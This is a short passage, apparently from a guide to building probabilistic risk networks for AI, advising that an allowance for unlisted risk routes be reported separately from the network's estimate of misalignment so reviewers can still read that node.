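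The 20% and the 10% are also guesses, and a builder who cannot defend them should describe the gap in words instead. Either way, the builder should report the allowance for unlisted routes separately from the network's output. If the builder raised the chance of misalignment to cover those routes without saying so, the total might look more cautious, but a reviewer who later found good evidence about misalignment would no longer know what that node's probability was meant to represent.
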